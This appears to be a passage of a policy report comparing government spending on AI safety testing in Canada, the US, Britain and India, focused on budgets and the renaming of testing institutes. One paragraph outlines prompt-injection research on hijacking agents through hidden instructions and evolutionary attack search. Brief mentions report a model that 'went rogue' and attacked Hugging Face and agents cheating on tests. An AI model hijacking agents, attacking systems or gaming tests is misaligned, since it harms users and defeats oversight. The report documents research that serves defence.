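Safety moved to the front of the strategy, but its share of new money stayed at around 2%. This gives little support to the naming view, although the 2024 package had already discussed safety, and a bigger change of wording might have had a bigger effect. The evidence for the multitask model is not much stronger. The 2026 strategy sets hard targets for its economic goals, including 250,000 jobs by 2031 and 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, but none for protection from AI risks. The model predicts that safety's share will fall in these conditions, but whether it fell at all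 depends on which total is used.

The institute's funding has risen. It has now been promised C$100 million in total, and if the second payment also lasts five years, it will have about C$20 million a year while the two overlap. Officials want the new money to pay for tracking risks and "transparent evaluations of AI models" as well as research, so the institute's work is probably changing too.

Trust is also a broader goal than safety, and many of the measures that build it cost the government little. The strategy promises privacy and online safety laws, labels for AI-generated content, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, and renewed funding for standards. Most of these have no published budget, so C$50 million is a minimum for safety spending. Still, other goals more readily received specific sums. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan,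 2026) reports that the program to help artists use AI also received C$50 million, and that the national AI institutes received C$130 million to turn research into businesses.

A later announcement could change the Canadian result. Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada was investing C$150 million in work on safer AI by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. This is three times the institute's new money. It's unclear whether the C$150 million is part of the C$2.3 billion June package. Safety's share of the June package would be 8.7% if it is, and 8.2% if the money is additional. Across both packages, safety's share would be about 5%.

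Supporters of the naming view could call the grant a delayed effect of the new strategy. Sceptics could answer that it went to the country's best-known advocate of AI safety when governments everywhere were worried, and that another scientist might have got nothing under the same strategy. Solomon was defending Canada's record that day, so he had reason to mention the largest number available. *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes him as saying the country was "advocating alongside our partners".

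### The Genesis Mission and the missing American share

The official American goal is explicitly competitive. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The flagship program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created on 24 November 2025. It brings together companies, universities, 15 federal agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI for scientific research.

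The mission had no defined budget when it began. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science to build "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world". Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* quotes the White House's list of uses for the money: research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities. Safety and testing are not on the list.

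This shouldn't be recorded as a share of zero, because research awards could support safety work without a separate budget line. An award could go to a team that studies why models invent results, and a chemist who relies on an AI system has good reason to check it. Such work is part of doing the science properly. Safety work inside Indian health projects or Canadian companies wouldn't need its own budget line either, and all the shares in this comparison exclude this kind of work.

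It is also unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money and what period it covers. The funds will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Some of the money may therefore go to existing research under a new name, which critics call mission-washing. Canada's 2% share would be $100 million out of $5 billion, and India's 0.2% would be $10 million.

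Safety shares are also hard to compare because Canada and India fund their safety institutes inside the packages they announce, whereas the US testing center belongs to the Commerce Department and has a separate budget. A complete American share would have to include the center's budget in both safety spending and the total for federal AI programs. Dividing the center's budget by the Genesis money would compare two unrelated programs.

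China is the other obvious candidate for the power group, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. In 2017 its State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which could as easily count as competitiveness. Calculating the share of China's spending that goes to safety would require a program total and a safety figure that cover the same activities. Without that share, China's spending isn't evidence for either side of the argument about national rivalry.

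Singapore's spending is also hard to link to a goal. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's budget committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, but this total doesn't show how much goes to safety. The paper also lists the sectors where the national strategy calls for more AI, which include two that sound like welfare (health care and public services) and two that sound like business (finance and logistics).

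### The figures side by side

Britain belongs in the comparison too, since its institute's £240 million came out of a £2 billion allocation with a known period.

| Program | Goal in the government's words | Total | Safety line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Genesis Mission | "premier AI for science ecosystem in the world" | $5 billion, period unclear | None named | Unknown |
| Britain, 2025 Spending Review | "the fastest AI adoption in the G7" | £2 billion over 4 years | £240 million | 12% |
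| Canada, 2024 | "secure Canada's global AI advantage" | C$2.4 billion, mostly over 5 years or less | C$50 million over 5 years | 2.1% |
| Canada, 2026 | "AI that builds Canada strong for all" | C$2.3–2.86 billion, in a 5-year strategy | C$50 million | 1.7–2.2%, or 8–9% of the official total with the Bengio money |
| India, 2024 | "robust and inclusive AI ecosystem" | ₹10,372 crore over 5 years | ₹20 crore | 0.2% |
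| Singapore | Wider use in business, health and public services (paraphrase) | S$1 billion over 5 years | Unknown | Unknown |

Britain and Canada make the most useful comparison because both governments say, in nearly the same terms, that they want businesses to adopt AI faster. Yet Britain gave safety a higher priority. Its share was about six times Canada's, or about 1.5 times Canada's 2026 share if the Bengio money counts.

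The countries also rank in the opposite order from what we would expect if naming safety as a goal led to more spending on it. Britain spends the highest share on safety, although its headline promise doesn't mention it, and India spends the lowest, although it made safety a pillar of its program. Supporters of the naming view could reply that the UK institute has its own mission, which matters more than a chancellor's slogan. But then the explanation would be the separate jobs recommended in the multitask literature rather than national goals.

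No country with a clear goal of national power has a usable figure for the share of spending that goes to safety. The table therefore can't show whether rivalry reduces safety spending or whether fear of attack increases it. The Genesis Mission is not proof that rivalry reduces it, because the mission's safety share is unknown and may not be small.

With only three countries, even a perfect match between goals and the shares spent on safety would prove little, because a random guess at their order would be right one time in six. India's classification could also be chosen after seeing the shares, since it fits different families of goals depending on which answer to parliament one reads.

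### Other reasons for the differences

The simplest alternative explanation is wealth. At 2024 exchange rates, annual safety budgets are about $500,000 in India, $7 million in Canada under the 2024 package, and nearly $80 million in Britain. Indian salaries are much lower, but even if everything cost a quarter as much there, India's budget would still be equivalent to only about $2 million.

A poorer country can also benefit from other countries' tests. If the British institute finds that a model helps with cyberattacks and publishes the result, Indian officials can read it for free. But India would have to pay for its own tests of how a model behaves in Hindi or Tamil, or in an Indian hospital, and those tests are closer to what its eight projects cover. India's low spending is therefore more sensible than it first looks. The same reasoning doesn't explain why Canada spent so much less than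 Britain, since the two countries have similar incomes per person.

**The presence of AI developers** probably affects safety spending too. A government with leading laboratories in its country has more to worry about and a better chance of getting access to unreleased models. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to figures quoted by Prabhakar and colleagues.

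India's government has approved a total of about 9.3 million hours of GPU time for its 237 subsidised projects. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours to pretrain one model, V3, in 2024. The chips differ, but India's entire allocation would cover only about three such training runs. An Indian official could reasonably decide to address dangerous abilities in Indian models later, though Indians also use foreign models.

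Canada again doesn't fit the explanation. Its strategy claims "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", referring to Cohere, and Canadian researchers helped invent the field. If the explanation were right, Canada's program should look more like Britain's, unless the strategy overstates Cohere's standing.

Governments can require companies to pay for safety work instead of funding it themselves. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document how the systems work, arrange for human oversight, and keep monitoring the systems after sale. Developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks have further duties. If 200 companies each spent €500,000 a year on these duties, Europe would have €100 million of annual safety work, but public budgets would show only the cost of enforcement.

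Much of that private spending might go on paperwork, and its timing is uncertain because the EU has revised the schedule for several of the high-risk duties. Even so, private spending means that a low public share in Europe could go with more safety work than a high share elsewhere. Chinese rules have a similar effect, because since 2023 the government has required many providers of public generative AI services to carry out security assessments at their own expense.

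The other competitiveness countries have made different choices about regulation. South Korea has a comprehensive AI law. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity, and has no penalties for companies. Canada has no plans for AI-specific regulation (Geist, 2026, *AI for All, Details to Follow*) and instead depends on privacy law and a voluntary code with 46 signatories, so legal requirements on companies can't excuse its low public share.

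These four countries are useful evidence for the sceptics. Their governments all want competitive AI industries, but they have disagreed about whether to compel companies, persuade them or pay for the safety work themselves. Prabhakar and colleagues chose the countries for variety, and their framework assesses policies as written, so the exact mix of approaches isn't a sound basis for generalising. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that a competitiveness goal doesn't determine a government's approach to safety.

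**Secret spending** is the hardest gap to deal with. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies may test models without publishing a budget, and this is probably most common in countries that put the most weight on national power. Public figures would then understate safety spending in the countries that the security view is about.

For the other countries, we can at least estimate how large the hidden spending would have to be. To bring Canada's 2024 package up to Britain's 12%, secret work on AI systems would have to cost about C$270 million, more than five times the institute's budget, which seems like a lot for Canada. Its strategy promises research with police and intelligence agencies, but on fraud, cyber defence and threat detection, which would mostly fall outside the narrow count. The word "safe" doesn't reliably indicate such spending. The Government of Canada's *A safe and sovereign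 Canada* (2026), a chapter of the federal budget, opens with armed conflict, cyberattacks, disinformation and financial crime.

### Computers set the total

One pattern holds despite these objections, and it has little to do with goals. Computing is the largest item in both programs that publish a full breakdown, at 44% of India's and 83% of Canada's 2024 package. Much of the British £2 billion is also for computing. A supercomputer costs hundreds of millions of dollars whatever its purpose, and a team of testers costs less, so a government that buys supercomputers will almost automatically spend a small share of its budget on safety.

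Removing computing from the totals raises Canada's 2024 safety share from 2.1% to 12.5%, because only C$350 million of spending remains besides the institute's. India's share rises from 0.2% to 0.35%. India therefore seems to give safety low priority on either calculation, whereas Canada seems to do so only when computing is included.

Canada gave its safety institute the same round sum, C$50 million, in two packages with different goals and contents, which suggests that officials set the institute's budget separately from the rest of the program. One match is weak evidence for this theory, and it doesn't explain why Canada budgeted so much less than Britain. That difference may depend on who founded each institute, what alarmed them at the time, and whether the country had companies worth testing.

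A program's stated goal is somewhat more closely related to the kind of safety work it funds than to the amount it spends. India's program for inclusive growth funds studies of fairness and privacy, and Canada's strategy for trusted AI funds evaluations that the public can read. The evidence for both examples is only a few lines of official text. A researcher could test the idea with little effort by asking someone to guess each program's goal from its list of projects, without telling them the country.

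## Does changing the mission change the money? The American testing center

The US testing center allows a comparison over time instead of between countries. It has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, since 2023, but its official purpose has changed several times. If stated goals drive safety spending, its budget should have changed too.

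### From safety to "super intelligence"

The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was safety, which always included weapons and hacking as well as accidents. IFP quotes the purpose of a loan from this period, which was partly to test models for "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that could help either a legitimate scientist or someone building a weapon.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP describes the center's new mandate as "more focused on national security risks and foreign developments".

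The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 recommendations. Over 25 of them name NIST, according to a presentation by the agency's AI staff (NIST, 2026). Under the plan, NIST should "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations" and study Chinese models. IFP points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so agencies have no legal obligation to follow it.

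The presentation also lists the center's five focus areas as of March 2026. The list doesn't include the word "safety". Two areas concern the spread of American AI, at home and abroad. The others are tracking competition with China, supporting "the secure deployment of U.S. AI", and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The latest change came with The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. Its purpose was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is now the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in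 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. For the moment the order left existing legal definitions alone, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*

By 12 October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The September order seems to have changed labels and little else. The next day, NIST updated its main AI web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which describes the work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. NASA retitled an explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), and cited the order by its number, 14434. In December some agencies were still using the term "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

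Setting standards for superintelligence, which usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, would be much harder than the center's present job, but nobody has reported that the order gave it new duties. The order is therefore a poor test of whether missions affect budgets. The changes of June and July 2025 are a better test because they altered what the center was supposed to do.

### Three years at $10 million

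The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Fiscal year | Mission at the time | Regular funding | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Safety | $10 million | None |
| 2025 | Safety until June, then standards, innovation and national security | $10 million | About $5 million |
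| 2026 | The same, plus the AI Action Plan duties | $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 | The same, under the "Super Intelligence" label | Undecided; the administration requested $27 million | None known |

The $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for technology projects. IFP counts half of it in each year, which gives the center an annual budget of $15 million. The actual split may have been slightly uneven. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows a $4.3 million transfer in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and this was probably the first part of the loan.

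These figures fit poorly with the naming view, which predicts that safety funding will fall within a budget cycle or two after safety leaves the mission. Congress gave the renamed center the same amount it had given the AI Safety Institute. The new duties brought no extra money. The only addition was the loan, which predates both the new name and the AI Action Plan.

Fiscal 2026 is only a partial test, though, because American budgets take so long to prepare. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST was already preparing its fiscal 2028 request in June 2026, more than 15 months before that fiscal year begins. On the same schedule, Lutnick's changes came too late to shape the administration's request for fiscal 2026. Congress could still have reacted to them, since it didn't settle the fiscal 2026 figures until January 2026, seven months after the center dropped "safety"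 from its name.

In the 2026 agreement, Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but a maximum for the center. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal technology spending, quotes a provision of "no less than $55,000,000" for the research and, within that, "up to $10,000,000" for the center. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the center.

### A request for $27 million

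The 2027 request was the first that officials could write with the new mission in mind. In it, NIST asked for $27 million for the center, up from $11 million. (Gates and Szakal give the requested total as $28 million.) The center's share of NIST's AI budget would rise from 19% to 37%.

This was the only program increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut quantum research by 32%, biotechnology by 35%, and the agency's total budget by more than half. Two-thirds of the total cut comes from not repeating one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28%. The center still did well for a small office in an agency facing cuts almost everywhere else.

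NIST justified the increase on competitive grounds, writing that the money would support "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

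This is roughly what the security view predicts, that a government will pay for testing because it wants to win. The timing also supports that view. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, so alarm about that model can't explain the increase. They might still have been reacting to an earlier event, such as the success of DeepSeek's models in January 2025.

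NIST also requested 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Salaries and benefits for the new staff would take about a third of the requested increase in the first year, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and services. The job titles don't show whether any of the new staff would study deception or loss of control.

A request isn't funding, however, and an administration can ask for popular things in the knowledge that Congress may refuse.

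### Congress and the missing increase

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the center a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called his own figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

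The science committee supported the center but authorized less than the administration had requested. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this to a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. The amount authorized is therefore a poor guide to how much the science committee valued testing.

The appropriations bills, which provide the money, were still unfinished in early December. The House version would give NIST's research $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate committee's draft is dated 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of that draft by the committee's Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate sum for the center. Neither total shows whether the center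 would get its increase, because $16 million is small enough to fit in either a growing or a shrinking NIST budget.

A stopgap law is funding the government in the meantime. It expires on 11 December, and the final figures are unsettled, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's level, about $10 million for the center. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless NIST found other money or had some left over, the center's budget fell by a third on 1 October, two days after Trump signed the Super Intelligence order.

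The center's funding also counts against the idea that scares drive safety budgets. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the center's work was urgent. By early December, neither the attack nor the alarm over Mythos had led to a confirmed increase in its funding.

### What the assigned duties would cost

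IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what the center needs. A minimal center would cost $26 million a year and provide basic tests, basic standards and a clearer picture of the main risks. A center that could do everything Lutnick and the AI Action Plan assigned to it would cost $84 million.

IFP sorted the center's duties into four kinds of work and estimated the staff each would require. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including the UK institute. These are the costs of the full version:

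| Work | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 |
| Everything else, including managers, support staff, contracts and computing | About 32 |
| **Total** | **Up to 84** |

The estimate assumes that each person earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 including benefits and other expenses. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, then adds 10% of that sum for outside contracts and 8% for computing. At these rates, $84 million would cover about 185 people and $6 million of computing. The center's $15 million would pay for at most 43 people at about $350,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

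Several of these assumptions are debatable. Most of the technical posts in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279, well below IFP's figure, so the government might build the same team for less. But Kratsios told Congress that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, so the government might also fail to hire them. IFP expects that the center's tests could run for many years before needing major updates. This looks optimistic for a technology that improves so quickly, and more frequent updates would raise the cost. Computing could also cost more if testers gave each model many attempts at long tasks.

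IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That result depends heavily on which British figures are used. The UK institute's funding from the 2025 Spending Review averages £60 million a year, slightly under 0.005% of total British public spending of about £1.3 trillion. The same fraction of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $320 million, though a narrower definition of the British budget would give a higher number. Either amount is far more than the full version of the center would cost, but testing doesn't become harder in proportion to a country's total budget, which includes unrelated spending such as pensions.

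IFP isn't a neutral source, because it wants Congress to spend more on the center. It also signed ARI (2026), a letter to the House appropriations committee from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies. Obernolte's figure of about $100 million is close to IFP's, and so is the UK institute's budget, which Transformer puts at almost six times the American center's. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the figures may not be independent, because people in this small field talk to each other and IFP used the UK institute as a benchmark.

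The lower estimate is perhaps more useful because it almost matches the $27 million request. If IFP is roughly right, the administration assigned the center $84 million of work, asked for enough to do a basic version of it, and by early December had no confirmed increase. With a gap that large, officials must choose which duties to neglect, and the stated mission may affect that choice even if it doesn't affect total funding.

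### What the budget misses

Several changes at the center in 2026 would not appear in any budget. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

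In October Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

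None of this required Congress to change the center's funding, and testers cost the same whether they publish their results or send them to a political appointee. But the results may be less reliable, because officials who report to the White House might hesitate to criticise a company the president likes or to clear one he dislikes. If the results were kept secret, outsiders would struggle to detect either bias.

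In its budget request, NIST chose the number of published reports on frontier models as the only performance measure for the $16 million. It promised eight reports in 2027 with the increase, rising to 12 by 2031, compared with four rising to five without it. If Congress approves the increase and the administration keeps its ban, NIST will have money for eight reports in 2027 but will not be allowed to publish any, so the budget alone would give a misleading picture of great success for safety.

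There is a reasonable case for bringing the testers closer to the White House. The center had only a marginal role in the government's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Chris Fall, then the center's leader, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have run their own tests a few days before the models went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the outcome. Nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to consider the center's findings, so an informal line to the president's staff might at least get them read.

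A testing institute can be both independent and influential, though. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer describes it as more influential within its own government than the American center is within its own. The same article notes that in documents accompanying recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British testers with finding several weaknesses and the Americans with none. This may understate the American work. The center's agreements with developers allow "confidential sharing of evaluation results", according to NIST's presentation, so companies may have fixed problems without mentioning who found them.

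### Why the budget didn't follow the words

Sceptics can point to continuity in the work as well as the money. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing and researching advanced models, as it had since the Biden administration. Although the center was devoted to "innovation", it still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

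The center's research on hijacking AI agents has continued since its change of name, but how the results are used has changed. In January 2025, before the change, the center published experiments on these attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The testers built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to test whether an agent would obey the hidden instructions. They have since built an evolutionary search for stronger attacks, which tries many versions, keeps the most successful and varies them again. In its March presentation, NIST uses the results to show that Chinese models are more vulnerable than American ones.

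The technique is much the same as before and would interest anybody who worries about unsafe agents, but the question is now about China as well as agents in general. The center has also published research on how AI agents try to cheat on tests, which fits traditional AI safety better than it fits any of the center's five focus areas. The new mission evidently shifted the center's attention without ending the earlier kind of work, at least until the publication ban made such work hard to see from outside.

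Congress's slowness explains some of the flat budget. The administration asked for more after changing the mission, and a ceiling that had little to do with AI limited the House bill. But the administration didn't have to wait for Congress. IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of the agency's main research account, which it puts at roughly $1.1 billion, and that the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off investments. The phrase "up to $10,000,000" may have made officials cautious. Still, if the administration had considered testing essential to winning the race, it could probably have found another $16 million.

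Dropping the word "safety" may also have protected the center's budget. The administration proposed cuts to most of NIST's programs, and an office that still had the name and purpose the previous president gave it would have been an easy target. Advocates seem to have noticed, since the letter from ARI and its allies asks for more money to maintain "the United States' edge", and its signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. If the signatories judged their audience correctly, leaving "safety" out of the mission may sometimes bring in more money for safety work. Nobody can check this directly, because no second American center kept the old name.

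Some members of Congress think the mission of the parent department matters as well. Transformer reports discussions about moving the center to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. But the recent trouble came mostly from the White House, and those departments answer to the same president.

It is harder to show that the new mission took away the center's independence. Lutnick changed the mandate in June 2025, but the removal of Burns, the publication ban and the reporting requests came at least ten months later, between April and November 2026, and mostly after the alarm over Mythos. Hostility to Anthropic may explain the removal of Burns, and the wish to keep hacking methods secret may explain part of the ban. A goal of national dominance could have made both easier to justify, and the security view did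 predict that governments would publish less. But the dates fit a simpler account, in which the White House took little interest in a small testing office until its results became politically important. The new mission better explains the center's interest in Chinese models than its loss of freedom to publish.

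## Does changing the mission change the money? The British institute

Britain removed "safety" from its testing institute's name in February 2025, four months before the United States did the same. The institute's yearly budget then fell slightly, but in October 2026 the government promised it a large increase. Under the naming view, the budget should fall after such a change, so the slight fall mildly supports that view, but the promised increase is hard to reconcile with it.

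### A change of name and a narrower remit

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI models and gave it £100 million. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its remit, as announced at launch, ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possibility of people losing control of AI altogether.

Labour came to power in July 2024 and published the AI Opportunities Action Plan the following January. The plan aimed for economic growth, but it also recommended that the government continue to support and expand the institute.

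Six weeks later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. Kyle told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's work didn't centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of his department would handle. Kyle also mentioned that the models themselves could be dangerous, and called the institute critical to understanding that risk.

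Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That seems fair for weapons and hacking. But the 2023 announcement had also included bias and misinformation, so ministers did narrow the remit.

The institute's one-sentence mission barely changed. On its website in 2024, it described the mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems. In April 2025 the science department, DSIT (2025), described it as equipping them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The American center, by contrast, gained a list of duties concerned with beating China. The British change is therefore a weaker test of whether a mission affects funding, and a small effect on the budget would be easy to miss.

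### From £66 million to £60 million a year

The table separates yearly sums from sums for several years.

| Date | Decision | Sum announced | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute | £100m | Start-up money, not an annual budget |
| April 2025 | First budget published under the new name | £66m | £66m in 2025-26 |
| June 2025 | Spending Review | £240m over four years | £60m from 2026-27 to 2029-30 |
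| October 2026 | Budget | A further £120m, period not stated | £60m if spread over two years, £40m over three, £30m over four |

The £66 million is weak evidence about whether the renaming changed funding. DSIT published the figure less than six weeks after Kyle's statement and described it as "continued investment", so officials had probably settled it earlier.

The 2025 Spending Review is a better test. That October, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* presented £240 million for the institute over four years as good news. A table that DSIT (2025) published the same day shows that the yearly budget had fallen by 9%, and a footnote says the money is to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy about what £55 million bought in 2025-26, a real cut of roughly a sixth from that year's budget.

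Of the nine organisations and programs in the table of the department's research spending, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programs get less in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky long-term projects, rises from £184 million to £400 million.

The timing fits the naming view. The multitask model could also explain the cut, because the Action Plan had just given officials a numerical target for computing capacity. But the cut was small, and there are more ordinary explanations. For example, the 2025-26 figure may have included one-off costs such as equipment. If the Treasury had taken the new name as permission to care less about testing, it could have cut much more. It is more awkward for ministers that they had agreed to the recommendation to make the institute bigger and then gave it only enough money to stay the same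 size.

The department's own goals later moved the other way. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists the department's priorities until December 2025 as economic growth, government productivity and empowering citizens. After a change of minister it adopted four new ones, including ensuring technology is "safe, trusted", with a particular focus on children online. By late May 2026 the Treasury had given it no money beyond the Spending Review settlement, according to a memorandum to Parliament from DSIT (2026). The department could still have moved money internally. But because budgets were set for four years, the new safety priority was unlikely to change spending quickly, so this is a poor test of whether it eventually would.

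The extra £120 million came in October 2026. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025-26.

Later official figures are less helpful. In November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said the Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million is close to the total for all the Budget's security items, including the institute. The £200 million might be the institute's £240 million, loosely rounded, or the £210 million for a separate plan for the government's own cyber security.

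### What the institute did with it

The government counted just over 30 technical staff at the institute in May 2024. DSIT's annual report puts the number at more than 100 for the year to March 2026, by which time the staff had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The technical team roughly tripled over a period that spanned the name change, although the initial money and promises behind that growth came before the change, in the "safety" period.

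Salaries probably take up less of the budget than one would expect. A hundred technical staff at £200,000 each would cost £20 million, under a third of the £66 million budget. The rest would have to cover support staff, computing, contractors and grants.

It is harder to find out how the institute divides its money between dangers, because DSIT's budget tables give it a single line. In October 2025, Lloyd's written answer *AI Security Institute* (2025) listed the most serious risks the institute studied as cyber, chemical and biological, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems. The criminal misuse team was new that year. Research on loss of control mostly belongs under autonomous systems. The AI Security Institute's website also lists work on alignment and on "control", meaning ways to prevent a model from doing harm even if its developers can't trust it.

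The institute's grants give a rough idea of its priorities. After the renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Ministers again made the growth argument, hoping the fund would raise public confidence and so speed up adoption.

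In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for the most traditional kind of AI safety research, with money from itself and partners including Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic. The fund was three times the size of the institute's security-themed fund, even though the institute had just dropped "safety" from its name. That ratio doesn't necessarily apply to the institute's whole budget, because partners supplied part of the £15 million and the institute's own staff may divide their time quite differently.

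The institute's publications lean toward security. DSIT describes its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a review of AI abilities in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, though the report also covers the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. One study featured on the website compares how well freely downloadable and closed models can hack. Another, published in *Science*, is about how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion doesn't clearly belong under weapons or crime, so the narrower remit evidently still allowed some research on social effects.

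Critics of security funding came fairly close to predicting what happened in Britain, where work on bias was cut first and loss of control remained as a security concern. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that ministers would explore covering loss of control through the regime set up by a cyber security bill. But Britain also has a dedicated fund for alignment, which is more than the critics would have predicted.

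The institute can't block the release of a model, a limit that has nothing to do with its budget. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Without the power to block a release, more testers might not have stopped it either. When an MP asked about giving the institute statutory powers, the minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

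Access to models is also voluntary. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Testing of the latest generation had begun by 12 October, after work with developers and the US government. If a developer refused access again, the institute's expensive testers could have no new models to work on.

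### The directors' letter

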